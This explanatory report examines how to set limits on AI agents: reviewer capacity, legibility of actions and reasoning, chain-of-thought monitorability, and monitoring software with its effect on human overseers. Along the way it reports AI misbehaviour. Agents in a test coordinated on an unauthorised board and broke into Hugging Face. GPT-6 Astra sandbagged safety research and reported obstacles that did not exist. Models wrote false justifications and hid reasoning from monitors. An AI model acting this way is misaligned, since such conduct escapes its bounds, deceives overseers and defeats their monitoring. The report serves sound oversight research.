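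Davenport's main example is an incident during an OpenAI test of about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davenport also draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. A paper from Google DeepMind applies Ostrom's work to agents and treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing them. DeepMind hopes that agents can monitor one another, whereas Davenport thinks people have to do it.

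Ten agents is close to the cap in the worked example only because of the numbers chosen there. If one action in a hundred needed review instead of one in ten, one reviewer could handle up to 150 agents. A company could also hire more reviewers, so Davenport goes too far in saying that no group of people could keep up. A fixed number is more practical to inspect, because counting agents is easier than checking a company's estimate of p.

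The Hugging Face incident supports Davenport in another way. The review formula treats each request as separate work, which is reasonable when the agents don't interact. Ten agents that can exchange messages form 45 possible pairs, while 1,200 form 719,400. A reviewer who checked each agent's actions separately might miss a plan that the agents had divided among themselves. When agents can communicate, the limit should therefore be lower than the formula gives, or the company should have people review the messages as well.

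A ban on large groups would also have prevented one of the best-known achievements of AI. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations that describe how fluids move can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on a related problem for about 50 hours. It then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes, and they found the proof in 88 hours. If ten agents had needed the same total working time, they would have taken ten years.

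Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that larger groups of agents may become a general way to turn computing power into better results, at least up to a point. It also warns that they may be prone to groupthink.

No overseer could have followed the run as it happened. The agents sent one another about 2.7 million messages, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. But checking the proof didn't require reading them. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reports that the agents' work resulted in a 165-page proof and a version written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An AI model spent another 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version. People then have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original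 problem, and the number of agents doesn't affect how much effort that takes.

The check covers the proof but not what the agents did to find it. Davenport notes that OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the agents had benefited from the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. OpenAI denies having seen that researcher's unpublished work, and the Lean version can't show whether the agents benefited from the data. The Hugging Face agents also got out of what was meant to be a closed exercise. A developer who wants to run thousands of agents without enough reviewers therefore needs a reliable check on the result and strong evidence that the agents can't affect anything outside the run. An office agent that sends emails and pays suppliers meets neither condition, so the number of such agents should depend on how much work reviewers can check.

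Even with computer checking, people also have to do some of the reading. RMF24 quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, on AI-written papers in general. He says correctness is not enough, because people also need to understand the mathematics, and AI sometimes explains it very badly.

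## Limits that keep an agent's behaviour understandable

Buzzard's complaint about badly explained proofs applies to other work too. A company may have enough reviewers to check every result its agents produce, and still have nobody who can tell what the agents are doing or why. Some observers need to follow an agent's actions and others its reasoning. A worker beside a robot arm needs to see early which box the arm is heading for. A doctor who gets an agent's advice on a prescription needs to know why it chose one drug over another.

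### Actions that reveal a goal

Roboticists have studied the worker's problem closely. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. This sense of "legible" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers an agent's reasons.

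Suppose two bottles stand 50 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. A straight reach for the bottle on the right is predictable, but for much of the movement an onlooker can't be sure which bottle is the target. If the hand swings out to the right first, the path looks slightly odd, but the target becomes obvious sooner.

Dragan and colleagues expressed this mathematically. Their observer assumes that the robot avoids wasted effort, so a goal seems less likely if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. If effort means distance, and both goals seemed equally likely at the start, then

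P(goal | path so far) ∝ e^(−k × detour).

The detour is the distance already travelled, plus the distance left to that goal, minus the direct distance from the start to that goal. The constant k describes how strongly the observer expects efficiency. With k at 0.3 per centimetre, an observer watching the straight reach would be 75% sure by the halfway point that the hand was going to the right-hand bottle. If the hand had swung out to 12 centimetres right of centre by then, the observer would be 92% sure, and the whole reach would be less than 2 centimetres longer. Dragan and colleagues scored a movement's legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving early moments more weight.

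They also showed people videos of a dot, a robot and a person reaching for one of two targets. Viewers generally identified the target sooner from the exaggerated reach, while the direct reach was closer to what they expected. An arm that swings too wide may seem to be reaching for something else, so in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far the arm could depart from the expected path. That limit depends on what the observer will accept, so measuring a human arm could not have supplied it.

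Software agents raise the same problem. A manager who asks an agent to archive old customer records knows the intended goal, so predictable steps are usually enough. But an agent that had misread the request and was about to delete the records might also begin by listing them. If the agent creates the archive folder first, the manager can tell right away that it plans to archive the records rather than delete them.

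Planning researchers have a related idea for whole sequences of actions. An explicable plan is one that matches what the observer expects, given what the observer believes about the agent and its surroundings. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had a robot choose the plan that minimises

cost + α × (distance from the expected plan),

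where α sets how much efficiency the robot gives up to meet expectations. A delivery robot that takes a long corridor because the short one is blocked looks faulty to anyone who hasn't heard about the blockage. Raising α would only send it into the obstacle. It does better to report the blockage, which makes the long route explicable by changing what the observer knows.

### Whose understanding sets the limit

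The same plan can therefore be clear to one person and baffling to another. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 3,000 photographs by date. An unaided human would rename them one at a time, while a human with tools would write a five-line script. A programmer can read the script in a minute and know what will happen to every file. Watching 3,000 renamings at two seconds each would take the same programmer 100 minutes, and they could easily miss a mistake. Limiting the agent to unaided methods would make its behaviour harder for the programmer to follow.

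A user who can't read code learns nothing from the script. They can understand each renaming, but reading 3,000 of them is as tedious for them as for the programmer. A list of old and new names, or one sentence with ten examples, would work better than either the script or the separate renamings.

Legibility therefore depends more on what the observer knows than on how a person would do the agent's task, because the observer isn't doing it. This means legibility doesn't favour either the unaided human or the tool-equipped one. A specialist can follow an expert's tools and shortcuts, while a lay user may need the agent to avoid or explain them. If several people need to understand the agent, the limit has to suit the least knowledgeable of them. An agent that prepares tax returns can use an accountant's methods if only an accountant reviews them, but if the client has to approve a choice,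 the agent must present that choice in terms the client understands.

The limit "whatever the observer can follow" becomes precise enough to state as a number once someone specifies the observer and what they need to follow. Reading is the easiest case to work out.

### Text that arrives 19 times too fast

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) reviewed 190 studies and estimated that the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction is 238 words a minute. A language model that produces 100 tokens a second, at about three-quarters of a word per token, writes 4,500 words a minute. A person would need almost 19 hours to read what it writes in one hour.

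A cap on pace based on a person doing the agent's task would use typing speed, which is around 50 words a minute for an ordinary typist. A reader can keep up with nearly five times that, 238 words a minute, so the reader is the right reference for pace. A reader of code or mathematics may need a much lower figure.

An observer with only an hour to spend on that hour's output could slow the agent, read a summary or read a sample.

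| Method | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent to 238 words a minute | Every word, in order, as the agent writes it | Speed: an hour's output takes 19 hours |
| Summarise the hour in 2,400 words | The agent's speed and the outline of its work | 99% of the text, chosen by whoever writes the summary |
| Read random passages for an hour | The exact wording, and a fair estimate of how common a fault is | The thread of the argument, and most rare events |

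Random passages would cover about 5% of the text, so the observer would have about a 5% chance of seeing an important decision that appears in only one passage. If the same fault appears in 20 separate passages, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. Sampling is therefore better for finding habits, while a summary is better for finding a single decision, provided the summary mentions it. The observer can read the summary first, then check whether it gives a fair account of a few passages picked at random.

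Slowing the agent makes sense when the observer has to object before the next step, but it doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they see or read. In March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol at ordinary tournament pace. Professional commentators had plenty of time to study the move, and some at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. A delay can make a match easier to watch, as the StarCraft commenter hoped, but these viewers needed to know the reason for the move.

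### Systems that reason as people do

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, wanted to make those reasons available by design. In February 2023 it proposed Cognitive Emulation, an approach to building systems that would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes how developers might break human reasoning into explicit steps and build a specific component for each, using language models sparingly. Users could follow the steps in ordinary language and edit any that were wrong. The design excluded autonomous agents, swarms, ever-larger models and training a whole system end to end towards a result.

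The proposal combined legibility with a limit on ability. Conjecture hoped that developers would always clearly understand what such a system could do, leaving human misuse as the main danger. Conjecture accepted that the system would be less powerful than the superintelligent systems other companies wanted to build.

Many readers found this attractive but too vague to assess. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* asked for examples of the building blocks and of an experiment that would count as part of the programme. It also doubted that understanding a system today would reveal what it could do later. It argued that someone who fully understood the brain of a two-year-old still couldn't predict what that brain would be able to do at 30.

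A commenter there asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within human capabilities. This is a serious gap in the idea, because each step could be one a human might take, written in plain English, and the steps could still arrive 19 times faster than anyone can read them. A system built this way would also need a speed limit.

Human reasoning may also be a poor standard for clarity. Strong chess players find many of their moves by intuition that they can't fully put into words, so a faithful copy of a grandmaster would be hard to understand for the same reason. Conjecture recognised this and wanted to keep the unexplained parts few and clearly marked. That would help, but people could understand every component and still not understand what hundreds of them do together.

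In March 2026 Conjecture's founder, Connor Leahy, announced that the company was closing and joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. Conjecture had said in 2023 that it would withhold most technical details to avoid helping competitors build more powerful systems, which left outsiders little to test. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the approach could have worked.

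### Chess programs that play like people

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess programs. They trained its neural networks to predict the move a person would make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. They built nine versions for players rated from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, and trained each on 12 million games between players at its level. Maia plays the move it predicts from the current position and the moves just before it, without searching through future positions.

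On games left out of the training, each version predicted moves most accurately for players near its own rating, getting about 52% right at best. When its rating was far from the players', it still predicted about 46%. Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, matched little more than 40% of moves at best, and it matched strong players more often than weak ones.

An organiser could use Maia to turn the idea of an explicable move into a numerical limit. If an agent has to play moves that a club player rated 1500 can follow, the organiser could forbid any move to which the 1500 version of Maia gives less than, say, a 5% chance. A similar rule in Go would have forbidden AlphaGo's 37th move. Such a rule would also make the agent weaker, since the best move is sometimes one that a 1500 player would never consider.

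The loss in performance can be worthwhile when the observer has to carry on from the agent's work. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested a form of chess in which two partners share a side and a coin toss decides which of them makes the next move. They paired strong programs with a much weaker partner, Maia. Programs designed to suit Maia beat an engine that was stronger at ordinary chess when each was paired with Maia. A good position is of little use to a partner who doesn't know how to play it, and an office worker who takes over an agent's half-finished spreadsheet may have the same difficulty.

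But Maia resembles people only in its moves. Its neural network is as hard to interpret as a superhuman engine's, and it can choose a move far faster than a person can. Someone who watches it play can often guess its next move without knowing how it decided.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train a model to explain itself to someone less capable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a large model, the prover, write solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether the solutions were correct. In some rounds the researchers told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In others they told it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced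 the verifier. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

When the researchers trained the model in the ordinary way, rewarding only correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made almost twice as many errors in judging them. As the researchers trained it over several rounds against the small verifier, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human judgements of clarity.

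Making the model legible reduced its accuracy gain to about half of what the researchers got by rewarding correct answers alone. They suggested that a developer could avoid some of this loss by training one model to find solutions and another to rewrite them clearly.

The small verifier in effect served as the reference observer, and the developer can change its size. A larger verifier could follow bigger jumps in reasoning, so the prover could probably leave out more steps and lose less accuracy, but a novice might no longer be able to follow the solutions. Before choosing the verifier, the developer has to decide who will read them.

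As training continued, people became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions. A prover that has learned to convince readers can do so with wrong answers as well as right ones. The method also needs problems with known answers, so a company could not apply it directly to areas such as business strategy, where nobody can supply the correct answer.

### What written reasoning leaves out

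Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like the explanation an observer wants, and it is often useful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and answers.

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores how much the text reveals by multiplying the share of bad cases a reader catches by the share of good cases the reader correctly clears. If a reader catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones, the score is 0.72. If the reader flags everything, it is zero. Longer reasoning tends to reveal more, but it also takes longer to read.

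Text can also be easy to read and still give the wrong reason for a model's answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a further experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications that left out the hint.

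The low percentages may exaggerate the problem. As Exame reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The false justifications are harder to excuse, since they would lead a reader to believe in a reason that the model had not used.

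A newer concern is that models are gaining control over what their reasoning text shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The 13 models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing. OpenAI considered this good news because a model that can't follow such simple instructions about its reasoning probably can't hide a plan there either.

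Six months later, the reassurance was out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, obeyed 60.9% of such instructions on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some simulated attacks that succeeded, Astra issued commands without writing any reasoning.

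OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the model is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. A model can therefore behave better and still be harder to understand. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

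In November, Wang, Low and colleagues looked for the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how much a model can do without writing reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models could do more without writing reasoning after some changes in architecture, and as they became better at predicting text in their initial training. Their control over written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and with training on text written by other models. The researchers concluded that reasoning text will become less informative as models become more intelligent.

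The finding on reinforcement learning partly conflicts with the March results, in which a small open model's control fell more than tenfold during such training. The effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards. Wang and colleagues also call their two measures imperfect. Control over the text doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors, as Inc. Russia reports.

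Evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) links better text prediction to more work done without written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models and found that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

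A cap on speed would not reverse this trend. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that when OpenAI's researchers used Astra for safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Most of the gap remained after the researchers removed every case in which Astra had refused or had written down a decision to hold back. One researcher, who had no evidence of a strategy, thought Astra treated the tasks as ethically dubious. An observer reading every word Astra wrote, at 238 words a minute, would usually have found no decision to object to.

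Training may help in cases where a cap can't. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward uses mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output: I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R), where R is the reasoning, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and all three improved. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool a monitor. But it doesn't measure whether a person can follow the reasoning, since a private code could be just as informative.

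### Testing whether people can follow

A company that wants a legibility limit can test it on people with the same knowledge as the intended observers. It could pause the agent at 40 random points, hide what comes next, and ask them what the agent is trying to do and what it will do next. If they get the goal right at 30 of the 40 points, they score 75%. The company can then change one thing at a time, such as the pace, the methods the agent may use or a one-line statement of intent before each stage, and keep the changes that bring the score up to its target.

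Reasoning needs a separate test, because an observer can predict an agent's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about its motives. The company could run the same task twice, changing one fact, such as whether the file includes a flattering email from a salesperson. If the agent picks a different supplier when the email is included but explains both choices by price, its explanation has left out the email's influence. As Zaman and Srivastava's objection suggests, a person should read the agent's steps before calling the explanation false, since the email may have affected how the agent compared the prices.

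These tests also show whether slowing the agent is worthwhile. If observers score 75% at both full speed and half speed, the company should look for a clearer explanation and let the agent run at full speed.

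## Whether overseers with monitoring software justify looser limits

The overseer who took 90 seconds to stop a faulty refund agent had no help from software. A real company would probably supply alarms, an automatic stop, or a second AI system to check the agent's work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one advanced agent now typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. A serious objection to basing safety limits on an unaided human is that, if overseers have such tools, limits that ignore them slow the agent for no reason. Contest organisers ban chess engines to keep a match fair, but an overseer isn't competing with anyone, so there is no similar reason to take the tools away.

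An article on Mondaq, a website for legal and business commentary, goes further and argues that unaided oversight of the most complex agents is already impossible. It says these agents are too opaque, too fast and too entangled with other companies' systems for anyone to follow, so only another machine can keep up with them. People would move from being "in" the loop, checking the agent's steps, to being "on" it, reading warnings and summaries from monitoring software. Factory safety systems and laptop security programs already work this way. On this view, a limit based on unaided attention would be set for a job that nobody will do. But the article concedes that AI companies released capable agents before the tools to control them were ready, and estimates that those tools need at least another year.

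### What a fast monitor does to the cap

Suppose the refund company buys a monitor that stops 95% of faults within one second, and the overseer still takes 90 seconds to stop the rest. The average response time is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 90 = 5.45 seconds.

This is about a sixteenth of the unaided time, so by the reaction-window formula the cap can rise about 16-fold, from 33 refunds a minute to 550, while the average loss per fault stays at $1,000. The monitor reacts 90 times faster than the overseer, but the cap can't rise 90-fold because the few slow responses account for most of the average reaction time. Even a monitor that reacted instantly would allow only a 20-fold rise if it missed one fault in 20.

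The average of $1,000 now combines two very different outcomes. At 550 refunds a minute, a fault that the monitor catches costs about $183, and one that it misses costs $16,500. If the company meant $1,000 as the most it could ever lose to one fault, the monitor doesn't justify raising the cap above 33 refunds a minute, because a person still takes 90 seconds to stop a fault that the monitor misses.

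A company that issues refunds every day can reasonably plan around the average loss if it can absorb an occasional $16,500 one. PocketOS could not have planned around an average for the deletion of its main database. A cautious company could also buy the monitor and keep the agent at 33 refunds a minute. The average loss per fault would then fall from $1,000 to about $61, and no fault would cost more than before.

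This calculation assumes that the monitor either catches a fault or keeps missing it. If it had an independent 95% chance of catching each wrong refund, it would miss two in a row only once in 400 times, and a single miss would hardly matter. Experiments with AI code reviewers suggest that misses repeat. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug in every run, but detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that only someone who knew the code's subject could spot. For one function, the reviewer objected to the wrong thing in all five runs and declared the code correct. With only five functions in each test, the percentages mean little, but running the same reviewer five times didn't help with that bug.

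### Where aided checking works

Good evidence supports the objection, and the best comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that compared two ways of reading mammograms among 105,934 women. Half the women received standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image. For the other half, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

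Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were found within two years of a clear screening result. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

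The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the effect of AI on both is therefore unknown. Even so, the trial was large, randomised and run in ordinary clinics, and the radiologists with AI did better than the pairs without it while reading far less.

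Legal review offers a smaller example. A court may issue a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond, but someone must first check that the claim meets a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant improved reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time on each requirement by over 25%. A similar saving would let the reviewer in the earlier staffing example oversee up to 20 agents instead of 15.

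### Why an agent is harder to check than a mammogram

The Swedish trial tested one version of a fixed tool on one kind of image. The tool's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations before the trial began. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but it did no better on cancers that appeared between screenings.

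Even a fixed tool can behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system alongside normal care at 12 British sites, they had to adjust its threshold because the incoming images differed from the earlier data. Software that monitors agents must handle much larger changes, because a company may replace an agent's underlying model, give the agent new tools or assign it a new kind of task within a single month.

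Unlike a mammogram, an agent may also adapt to whoever or whatever checks it. If developers reward it for work that passes the monitor, training may favour behaviour that the monitor misses. A screening programme learns about many of its misses within two years because patients come back with cancer, but a company may never learn that its agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person.

The tools also differ in how much work it takes to check their advice. A radiologist can judge a highlighted area in moments. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept it. The trial didn't test this explanation,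 but if it is right, a monitor's written verdict on an agent's work will be harder to use than a mark on an image.

The "on the loop" argument would have people check agents from machine-written accounts, and researchers have recently tested people doing this job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with an agent that browses the web. In one, people used the agent's ordinary record of steps, summaries and screenshots while it carried out several tasks. For a question about the price of aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

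They then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate gain in accuracy, so better displays may still help, but the results suggest that a company shouldn't assume faster reviews are more accurate.

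*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty among programmers. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made a mistake that failed automatic checks, and sometimes made a mistake that passed them. Participants readily caught the mistakes that failed the checks. They often missed the others while remaining highly confident, either because they ran only generic tests or because they misread the evidence. People evidently pay attention when software flags a problem, but they can take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

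AI reviewers can also give people more to read without much benefit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a much lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, but an overseer who has to dismiss five out of every six warnings has less time to consider the rest.

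All of this evidence has limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee it in real work. It is also uncertain how well monitors will work in the future, because AISI found that models are becoming harder to monitor and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

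### What a monitor does to the person behind it

The 16-fold increase depends on the overseer responding to missed faults as quickly as before. Two well-known findings suggest that the overseer may respond more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators lose practice and awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when the machine fails and they are most needed. The second finding is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it.

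Sánchez describes an experiment on automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. The fall could be smaller in a clinic, because few real systems make so many mistakes and no patient depended on these answers, but the experiment still shows that expertise alone doesn't protect people from automation bias.

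Another study is closer to the refund example because it looked at what people do when the machine fails to raise an alarm. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they found 71% when working alone but only 39% when using the AI.

If those figures applied to the refund agent, the monitor would catch 95% of faults and the overseer would catch 39% of the rest, for a total of 97%. An overseer working alone would catch 71%, so the company would be much better off with the monitor, even though it made the overseer less alert. But about 3% of faults would get past both, twice as many as a manager would expect from the overseer's unaided record.

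The effect on the cap could be larger, because an overseer who trusts the monitor may take much longer to notice what it missed.

| Faults the monitor misses | Time to stop a missed fault | Average response | Refunds a minute for an average loss of $1,000 | Cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 33 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 90 seconds | 5.45 seconds | 550 | $16,500 |
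| 10% | 90 seconds | 9.9 seconds | 303 | $9,100 |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 31 seconds | 97 | $19,400 |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 91 seconds | 33 | $19,800 |

If the overseer takes half an hour to notice a fault the monitor missed, the monitor doesn't justify raising the cap. A company that had already raised its cap to 550 would lose $330,000 to each such fault. The overseer might easily take half an hour, since someone who relies on warnings has little reason to open individual refunds when no warnings appear.

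### Overseers whose skills change

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who spends months approving an agent's work gets less practice at doing the work, weighing evidence and spotting anything unusual. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire those skills. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write confident, simplified plans that are even harder to judge.

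There is little direct evidence of lost skill, and most of it comes from medicine. Sánchez found only one study that measured it, from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

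A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a small decline.

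These studies don't show that overseeing agents will make people worse at overseeing them, but they give companies good reason to check. A person's unaided ability can change, so a rule based on it needs more than one measurement. If the refund overseer's unaided response time rose from 90 seconds to two minutes after a year with the monitor, the worst-case cap would have to fall from 33 refunds a minute to 25. Unless the company repeated the test, it would keep using a limit based on skills its overseer no longer had.

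Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to preserve those skills. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, so a refund supervisor might process a batch by hand each week. On important cases, they would record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer couldn't influence them. The company would plant known errors in the agent's work, and anyone who missed them might need a break, different duties or retraining. It would also limit long sessions and rotate people between tasks, partly to prevent approval fatigue. Nobody who stood to gain from an action would approve it, and the company would drop targets that reward quick approvals.

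Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that one of these measures, tracking how carefully people review, is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. The paper is an argument drawn from research in several fields, not a test of the full set of measures on people who oversee agents.

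Mitchell and colleagues accept that better software would help, and some of their proposals are software improvements, such as grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. But they argue that explanations can be wrong and still depend on the reader's judgement, which using the agent may weaken. A display can't make an overseer less tired or teach them the work, but the Swedish trial shows that good software can outweigh such problems in some jobs. A company therefore has to measure the person and the software together.

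### When a tool-equipped overseer is a sound reference

A company can reasonably base a limit on an overseer with tools if four conditions hold. One is that the monitor is independent of the agent. Two monitors that each miss 5% of faults would both miss only 0.25% if their failures were unrelated, but still 5% if they always missed the same faults. Likewise, if the agent and monitor are built on similar models, a misunderstanding that causes the agent's mistake may also hide it from the monitor. When *The Specification as Quality Gate* extended its tests to four models from three families, detection still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. A company therefore can't assume that a second monitor from another supplier will catch what the first misses. An ordinary program that compares every refund with the original order would fail for different reasons from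 an AI model. The agent should also have no access to the monitor's settings.

The company also needs a measured miss rate. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers then studied 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors hadn't noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. A refund monitor with that miss rate would justify about 50 refunds a minute instead of 550. Measurement matters even more for agents because, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers still have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work.

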